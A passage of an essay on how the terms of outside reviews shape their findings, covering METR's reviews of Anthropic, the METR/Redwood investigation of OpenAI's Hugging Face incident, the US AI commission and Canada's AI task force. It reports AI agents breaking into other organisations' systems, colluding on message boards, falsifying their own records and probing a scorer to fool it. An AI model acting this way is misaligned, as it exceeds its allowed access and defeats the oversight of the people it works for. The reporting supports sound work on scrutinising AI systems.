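METR published two more documents on 5 November, after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its researchers. This work had begun before the October arrangement and was separate from it. One document assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the other reviewed the August risk report's discussion of the subject.

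In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought it plausible the models had already crossed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, quotes METR's judgement that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could make that judgement because it had also read the private version.

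Readers could check very little of this. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked those rights, readers might have assumed that the remaining evidence was all there was.

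Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the danger that worried METR.

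That argument is serious, but outsiders cannot test it without the redacted material. Anthropic's commercial interest does not settle the question either, because the company was about to sell shares to the public, and news of faster progress might attract investors as easily as alarm regulators.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might well interpret the same data differently, but they cannot see it. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She also thought it premature to talk about auditing the companies'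 claims when the companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

### The investigation agreed in September 2026

METR had meanwhile agreed to a more specific investigation, into incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had disclosed four of these. It found the fourth while collecting records to give METR, so METR's involvement had some effect before the investigation began.

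Anthropic published the main terms in September. METR would have wide-ranging access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents. It could talk to employees, who would have permission to share confidential information. The agreement would initially run for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. METR had also investigated an incident at OpenAI that summer.

The permission for employees is a clear improvement on the 2025 pilot review, when METR conducted only one interview. The time limit is the weak point, because an extension needs Anthropic's consent and the company could in principle end the work just as it became uncomfortable. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, which is reassuring but not binding. The terms Anthropic described in September concerned access and time. If the October publication terms also cover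 this investigation, Anthropic cannot veto the result, because those terms extend to findings about incidents.

METR does not appear to have published any findings by 20 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that the report of 5 November was separate from this investigation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its published assessments, and on 20 November the list included no report on the Anthropic incidents. An eight-week term that began in September would have run out by late November unless the two sides extended it. A short delay is not suspicious in an investigation of this size, and because Anthropic announced the agreement publicly, people will notice if no report ever appears.

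## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on hacking exercises that OpenAI had set them, some of which were impossible. OpenAI then asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, and their 91-page report came out on 26 August.

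In its reviews of Anthropic, METR had judged an argument that the company wrote. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt instead had to establish what had happened, using records that OpenAI held. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms they worked under. Some terms limited what the investigators could learn, and others limited what they could tell readers. Either kind can leave a review incomplete without deciding its conclusion, because investigators who are allowed to examine only one week of an event can still conclude that what happened that week was disastrous.

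### The seven questions

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators were to find out which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, and how they reasoned. The investigators were also to say whether the agents had concealed their actions or worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed to their misbehaviour.

Reporters for the New York Times later wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms", in an article that The Indian Express also ran as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, but that seems too strong a description of the questions. Six of them closely resemble questions that METR itself had proposed the day before, in a post on how to investigate such incidents. The investigators' questions also allowed answers that OpenAI would not have liked. One asked whether the agents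 had tried to conceal their actions, and the investigators answered that the agents had.

The agreement left out much of the rest of METR's list. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for repair were also out of scope. METR had wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

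OpenAI added the seventh question, about the test. Together with the exclusion of training, it came closer than any other term to deciding the answer in advance. The investigators could ask whether the test encouraged the misconduct but not whether the training did, so they could only report a cause that lay in the test. Wijk and colleagues explained that an impossible task drives agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the test's developers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets could not be broken in the intended way. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have explained why they took requests from one another, but the investigators could not pursue this because training was excluded.

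The question was still reasonable, and the answer was not favorable to OpenAI, which had chosen to run the test. Wijk and colleagues also said that they had not looked into training, so readers can allow for that gap.

### The dates

OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened. Hugging Face's account and the agents' records support the end date. The investigators had no mandate to check whether a model had gained such access before 26 June.

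These dates suit an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but they exclude earlier and later misconduct. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July.

In practice the period was even shorter, because almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. This probably explains why published accounts differ. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, as does Greenblatt's summary for Redwood (2026), which has the same title as the full report.

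The limits on subject probably mattered more than the limits on dates. In a letter to Sam Altman on 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company had let the tests continue. Both warnings fell within the agreed period, but the investigators could not assess why nobody had stopped the tests, because safeguards were out of scope. Casar took his dates from the published reports, so the terms did not keep the warnings from the public, but readers had only OpenAI's explanation of them. OpenAI said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had validated its key findings.

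### Two days that became six

The original plan gave the investigators two days at OpenAI's offices. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and wrote a draft after each visit. Their timeline therefore gives a fairly good idea of what they would have concluded if OpenAI had held them to two days.

The investigators started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200. The full contents of the agents' message board, some 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. In their draft of 1 August, they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the material was and had very little time to examine the larger sets.

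On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. OpenAI replied that gathering it would take substantial extra time and chose to go ahead with the existing sets, but invited the team back for 5 and 6 August. During that visit the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written about the attack were missing from the investigators' transcripts. The team recorded this as a limitation in the next draft. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity.

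OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had picked by a simple text search, and the team returned on 15 and 16 August. The investigators estimated that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

The extra days changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the last visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. Cotra told the New York Times that they did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until their last day. A report based on the planned two days would have been honest and included a warning that it was incomplete, but it would have missed some of the most alarming facts.

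OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, which it was not obliged to do. It also had a motive beyond generosity, since a company that plans to call a report independent has some reason to remove a warning that the investigators saw less than a third of the activity. Stating the limitation in each draft seems to have helped the team get more data, though OpenAI could have refused.

According to The Indian Express, the investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

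The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was an understandable precaution with a model that had just led an attack, but it meant the investigators could not change the model's instructions to test whether the agents were capable of worse, a question the agreement had already excluded.

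### An OpenAI model read most of the evidence

Many of the transcripts contained millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that using agents for the analysis sometimes went badly. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team ran twelve searches across the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. Greenblatt, who jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", later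 wrote in a post that Mother Jones quotes that such output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Some of the errors may have been systematic. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and worried that its summaries made the agents' reasoning and deceptions look more innocent than they were. The summaries might also have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. The researchers could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, although they saw no specific case of it.

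This matters most for the report's more reassuring findings. The investigators concluded that agents only rarely seemed motivated to hide from people rather than from automated checks. That conclusion relies heavily on Sol's searches, and an early search for deception missed the falsified records. The estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board is firmer, because it seems to rest largely on the plain text search.

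The team used AI partly because of the time limit. They wrote that the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. They also thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

### What OpenAI could keep from readers

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. Nearly everything they had learned was non-public, so on a literal reading OpenAI could have removed most of their evidence.

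The investigators protected themselves with a statement on the front page that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to mark each redaction. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the text mention it, the investigators would have had to change the statement, and readers would at least have known that something was missing.

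The redactions the investigators describe are mostly technical. OpenAI removed figures on the amount of data, some context on how it had trained and used the main model, and details of how the team estimated gaps in the records. It also limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report the investigators gave OpenAI had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and labeled them as such.

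The investigators had read the originals, but this limit made their interpretations harder for others to check. Judging whether an agent knew it was doing wrong can depend on its exact words. In at least one case, the investigators left out a paraphrase because they were unsure what the agent had meant and a paraphrase would have sounded more certain than they were.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. In response, the investigators made corrections and edited for "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Investigators should correct factual mistakes, but changes of emphasis and tone are more worrying because many people will read only the first pages. METR had published both versions of two of its Anthropic reviews, but this time it published only the dates of the drafts, so outsiders can't tell whether the edits softened anything.

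The investigators may have softened parts of their report without OpenAI asking them to. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims. Few reviewers admit to this kind of pressure, and the admission helps readers, but readers still can't tell which judgement calls the investigators would have made differently without that pressure.

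OpenAI had the investigators' drafts from the beginning of August and used their findings in its own report, which it published on the same day as theirs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. The credits were not income, but without them the team could not have analysed most of the transcripts. OpenAI also increased the speed at which the team could use the models tenfold between the first visit and the last. The team therefore relied heavily on the company it was investigating, though the credits gave its members little personal reason to be lenient.

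### Whether the terms fixed the answer

OpenAI chose whom to invite, and Casar called the investigators "hand-picked". But METR was an odd choice if OpenAI wanted leniency. METR's May report on four AI companies had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and METR had just publicly called for deeper investigations than the one OpenAI offered.

The investigators also reported much more than OpenAI had first disclosed in July. They reported that agents on the message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

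The team also contradicted OpenAI on a central point, the agents' reason for breaking in. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference in early August, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) credits the discoveries to the company's own inquiry as well as the outside one. But the outside investigators published evidence the company didn't. The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning by the models. The investigators' thirty excerpts are few, but they let readers form some opinion of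 their own.

The investigators were free to reach conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI on the questions they were allowed to ask, and they reached several. The terms of reference limited what the review covered far more than they determined its answers, except partly on the question about causes. The Climate Working Group was in nearly the opposite position, because its charge was fairly open but its members were very unlikely to reach any conclusion but one.

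OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described this coverage fairly, calling the outside work an assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident". OpenAI's reply to Casar on 31 August is more troubling. He had asked how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, whether the company had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and how it had classified the models' dangers beforehand. OpenAI pointed him to several documents, including the METR and Redwood report, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate most of what he had asked about.

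### The argument in September

The New York Times article appeared on 3 September. Its main criticism was that OpenAI had limited the detailed outside investigation to one week and a few days in the office, while only OpenAI's less detailed report covered the whole two months. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and said OpenAI would use what it had learned to better support later investigations.

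The investigators had used similar words. They called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and Greenblatt repeated the phrase in his summary. But Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, told the Times that the investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of what had happened. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it.

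These judgements are compatible, because an investigation can set a useful example by happening at all and still leave out the part that matters most. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, compared the terms with those in the nuclear and aircraft industries, where she said investigators get access to systems even though the companies also care about their intellectual property.

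Casar's letter called OpenAI's response insufficient. He had asked the company to release the agents' logs, and he wrote that six days of supervised access for chosen investigators "is not public release". He was right, because a review by three people, however open its terms, does not let anyone else repeat the analysis, and the investigators warned that they had probably not caught all the errors. OpenAI could reply that unredacted logs would expose trade secrets and perhaps hacking methods, but that would not explain why it did not answer his questions about dates and numbers.

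A week later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about new evidence. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about it by June and had taken steps to cut off access.

The discovery does not refute the August report. Wijk and colleagues had estimated how much of the communication behind one attack they had captured, and mentioned that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. But the discovery does bear on whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, a question the agreement had excluded. Outsiders found evidence on that question on public web pages within two weeks of the report's publication, while the people with access to OpenAI's records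 had no mandate to look for it.

Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any data and whether it had told them about the German site. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. OpenAI's 2024 publication rule did not require it to disclose such rejections. Blumenthal wanted answers by 24 September, and used the case to argue for his bill to make independent audits mandatory.

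### The dismissed employees

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the beginning of October. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

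OpenAI denied this. Its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints their statement in full. OpenAI also said that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and that the letter the three published said he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them".

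Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three allegedly mishandled. The dismissals came weeks after the report, so they cannot have affected it, but they may make employees more guarded with the next team of investigators. The August team depended on employees to explain how OpenAI had assembled the data, and one employee helped the team check almost 19 million further entries from the system that had carried the message board.

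### The terms OpenAI has agreed since

In a separate project during the same weeks, between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, one of the safeguards that the incident investigators could not assess. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system*, a Reuters story of 22 October, reports that the researchers had deep access to internal code and documents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the agreement allowed only a broad summary to be made public. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions.

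The two jobs had nearly opposite terms, though both could be called "independent". The testers of the monitoring system could apparently learn a lot about OpenAI's safeguards but tell readers little. The incident team had a narrower subject and published 91 pages on it.

In November, OpenAI also agreed to admit assessors from four organisations, including METR. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. This brings it closer to the causes it could not examine in August. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and had given Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

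The terms for Apollo Research, another of the four, show the clearest improvement for readers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

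## The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2021

In August 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body of 15 people, to advise lawmakers and the president. It started work in spring 2019 and delivered its final report in March 2021. Fourteen officials from both parties appointed its members, whereas one person or a small group had chosen the members of Team B, the Climate Working Group and OpenAI's committee. The NSCAI is therefore a useful test of whether dividing the power to appoint members prevents a narrow panel.

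### The mandate

The commission's terms of reference were in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, one of the annual laws that set US military policy. The American Institute of Physics names Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, as the key lawmaker behind it. Congress established "an independent Commission to review advances in artificial intelligence" and related technologies. A review could reach any conclusion, but the next instruction, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), was narrower. It told the commission to consider which "methods and means" the country needed to develop AI further. The purpose was to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States".

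This asked the members how the United States should advance AI. Congress had already decided that it should.

The Act also listed subjects for the commission to examine, which NSCAI's *Final Report* summarises. Some were open questions, such as the ethics of AI and the risks of using it in war, so the members could have recommended strict limits on particular uses. Others contained assumptions. Asking how to sustain a technological advantage assumes that the country has one and should keep it, and asking how to encourage data sharing assumes that more sharing is good, which a privacy campaigner might dispute.

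*New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, said Congress intended the law to "maintain and accelerate" American AI research and adoption. The commissioners took the same view, writing in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) that the commission had been determined since its inception to "accelerate U.S. efforts to win the AI competition". They called their final report a strategy for "winning the AI era".

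An elected legislature is entitled to settle a policy and then ask experts how to carry it out. But the report is not independent evidence that the United States should speed up, because Congress did not ask the commission whether it should.

### Who chose the members

The chairmen and senior minority members of six congressional committees each appointed one member of the commission. Republicans chaired all six committees in 2018, so each party made six of these appointments. The Secretary of Defense appointed two more members and the Secretary of Commerce one. In his signing statement, President Trump welcomed the commission but objected that members of Congress would choose 12 of the 15 members of a body in the executive branch.

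NSCAI published the list of members and the people who nominated them:

| Member | Background | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive of Google | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy defence secretary | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
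| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former telecommunications regulator | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | In-Q-Tel, a venture fund for the intelligence agencies | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce (no individual named) |
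| José-Marie Griffiths | Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist | Wilbur Ross, Commerce Secretary |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | James Mattis, Defense Secretary |
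| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant defence secretary | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Google | James Mattis, Defense Secretary |

### Whether many appointing hands prevent a narrow panel

Four members were serving executives of large technology companies. The chair had run one of those companies, Google, and two more members were technology investors. The other eight were former officials or worked at universities and research institutes, several of which do a lot of government-funded research.

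Informed opinion on military AI was much more varied than the commission's membership. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed a pledge that year not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. Civil liberties groups wanted tighter controls on government use of AI. None of the 15 commissioners came from a civil liberties group, an arms control organisation or the protest movement inside technology companies. The panel had some awareness of danger, since Matheny had published research on the risk of human extinction, but no member was known for opposing the military use of AI.

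The membership could have turned out this way even if the fourteen officials who chose it never consulted one another. Each had one or two seats to fill and good reason to choose somebody eminent whom the Pentagon would listen to. Schmidt was an obvious candidate because, as Inside Defense noted, he already chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department on technology. No one was responsible for checking the whole list for missing views.

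Congress had also narrowed the range of likely members when it decided who could appoint them. The six committees with that power dealt with the armed forces, intelligence and commerce. The judiciary committees, which handle much of Congress's work on civil liberties, could not appoint anyone.

Because the appointments were divided, no single sponsor could pack the panel with allies, as critics accused Team B's sponsors of doing, and neither party could dominate it. But dividing them could not protect the commission from a view that nearly all the appointing officials shared. Two Republicans, a Democrat and a Defense Secretary appointed the four technology executives, so neither party alone was responsible for industry's strong presence.

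### The case for practitioners

Four of the commissioners told Congress that they represented "a diverse group of technologists, business executives, academic" leaders and security professionals (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021, *Joint Written Testimony*). The group was diverse in occupation, and there are good reasons to appoint such people. In 2018 private companies employed many of the leading AI specialists and ran the largest computing systems. Someone who has deployed AI across a huge organisation can tell the Pentagon which plans are realistic, and a panel of the technology's critics might have known much less about that.

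The companies were also rivals for government work, so an Oracle executive would probably have objected to a recommendation written to suit Amazon. Their rivalry offered much less protection against recommendations that suited all of them, such as a larger budget for AI. Practical experience is most useful for deciding how to adopt a technology, and it gives an executive no special authority on how much surveillance citizens should accept or whether a machine should be allowed to kill.

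### The lawsuit

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, asked for the commission's records in 2019 and sued that September. In its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), EPIC argued that the commission was breaking the Freedom of Information Act and FACA, the law on advisory committees later used against the Climate Working Group. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private. According to EPIC, the commission had published no notices, agendas or minutes for them.

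The government first argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so owed the public no records. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument on 3 December 2019. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, McFadden (2019) noted that the Freedom of Information Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and that Congress had used almost those words in the Act that created the commission. The same Act expressly exempted a different commission, on cyberspace, from the information law.

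The government then reversed its argument, saying that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. McFadden rejected this on 1 June 2020 and held that the commission had to obey both laws. He also rejected a claim that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have taken the group outside FACA. They were temporary appointees who had other jobs and met as a full commission every other month. He quoted an appeals court's warning that FACA would be easy to avoid if officials could put private advisers on the government payroll for a short time.

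He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records. EPIC had not asked him to decide whether the membership was fairly balanced, so he did not rule on the part of FACA that bears most directly on the choice of members.

### What became public, and whether the work changed

The commission started handing over records in January 2020 and held its first public meeting on 20 July, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). The records included a report on best practice for advisory commissions that the commission had received in early 2019. EPIC (2020) noted that the report contained no recommendations on transparency or public participation.

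The commission held five public sessions lasting about 15 hours in total, released more than 2,500 pages in response to information requests and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The commissioners cite these figures in the preface to their final report as evidence of their commitment to transparency, but do not mention that a judge had ordered them to open the meetings. All five sessions were plenaries, and much of the drafting probably happened in the smaller working groups, which met monthly.

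Openness does not seem to have changed the direction of the work. The commission's March 2020 recommendations, published before the ruling, covered research funding, military applications, the workforce, hardware, cooperation with allies, and ethics. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, published that October, covered nearly the same subjects in nearly the same order, though it put ethics and international cooperation under one heading. Headings are a crude measure, and public comments may have improved the details. But the commission had worked for more than a year and published its main themes before outsiders could observe it.

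The members unanimously approved a set of recommendations at their first open meeting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020), and later did the same for the final report (Datanami, 2021). They may have worked hard to reach agreement in private, but unanimous votes are also what one would expect from 15 people who agreed on the main question from the start.

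EPIC and the government settled in July 2021. In Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), EPIC calls the case a great success because it forced the commission to open key meetings. The case did succeed in letting the public see the commission's deliberations, but it gave the public no say in choosing the members.

### From mandate and membership to recommendations

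Defense One (2021) reported that the commission wanted annual federal funding for non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026. This recommendation follows directly from the commission's mandate to find ways to foster investment in research, but it also suited many of the members. EPIC objected that the panel included executives of companies that regularly compete for defence contracts and stood to profit from its advice. Universities and research institutes stood to gain too. A panel of academics might well have asked for as much, so the recommendation is weak evidence of the technology companies' influence.

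The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, though it wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Its mandate covered the risks of military AI without suggesting a conclusion, so the members were free to support a ban. There were serious arguments against one, including the difficulty of checking whether other countries complied. But many researchers favoured a ban, and a panel that included some of them would probably have split or at least published a dissent.

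Some recommendations went against the members' apparent interests. One was a digital services academy, an accredited university to train technologists for the civil service. It would compete with the members' companies for talented people, and a department with its own engineers is harder to sell to. The commission also worried that only the largest technology companies and countries could afford to make AI breakthroughs, according to The Washington Times (2021). It proposed $40 billion to expand and "democratize" AI research, which it called a modest down payment, according to VentureBeat. This is a weaker example than the academy. The money would help smaller rivals of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but those companies rent out the large amounts of computing power that researchers need, so they might have got much of it back.

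### Schmidt's investments

Five months after his appointment, Schmidt invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight. CNBC reported in October 2022, in an article reposted by Newsio (2022), that this was the first of several direct investments he made in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC treated the investments as a possible conflict of interest but found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule or law. It also noted that Congress had designed the commission as an outside group of industry participants. A spokesperson for Schmidt told CNBC that he had followed all the rules.

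Some later accounts exaggerated Eric Schmidt's power. The Denver Gazette's *Former Google CEO held stakes in AI companies while consulting federal government* said he had provided tax funding to businesses developing AI, but the commission could only make recommendations.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into an investment linked to that industry in 2019, while he was publicly warning about China's use of AI. The watchdog group presents this as hypocrisy. The investment also suggests that he was not simply giving advice to suit his portfolio, since a harder American line on China could have hurt that investment.

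Schmidt had a fortune of $23.5 billion in 2021, so a stake in a freight start-up is unlikely to have changed his advice. His career is a more plausible influence. After decades of building and funding technology companies, he may sincerely believe that the country needs more of what they make, and selling his shares would not change that belief.

### What later policy took up

Congress adopted several of the commission's proposals in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, before the commission finished its final report. The commissioners had made this easy by supplying draft legislation. The adoption of these proposals is not independent evidence that the advice was good, because the armed services committees write the act every year and their leaders had appointed four of the commissioners, including the chair and vice chair. The act was named after Thornberry, who had chosen Schmidt.

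The commission's call for American leadership in AI hardware was also in line with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidised domestic semiconductor factories. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that Schmidt and his proxies played a major part in shaping the law, and that his investments could benefit from it. Many others wanted the subsidies, including chipmakers and officials worried about shortages, so the commission's influence is hard to judge.

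Schmidt kept the work going after the commission closed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the team behind the 756-page final report would continue as the Special Competitive Studies Project, with funding from his family's nonprofit. *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025) describes an AI exhibition that the project was holding in Washington by June 2025. Congress had divided the choice of commissioners among 14 officials, but Schmidt could now pay for the successor himself, and a private project does not normally have to open its meetings under FACA.

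## Canada's AI Strategy Task Force, 2025

In September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, gave a panel of experts 30 days to advise on a new national AI strategy. The public had a month to answer an online survey on the same questions. By comparison, the US commission on AI worked for about two years before delivering its final report. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that ran the consultation, published the questions, the members' reports and the public's answers, so outsiders can examine how the deadline affected the advice.

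### The members

The Government of Canada (2025) announced the task force on 26 September as part of a "national sprint". Each member took one of eight themes and was to consult a network of contacts about it. The names and themes below come from ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*. Investors, business associations and start-up programmes count as business in the division by sector.

| Theme | Business | Universities | Nonprofits, think tanks and unions |
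|---|---|---|---|
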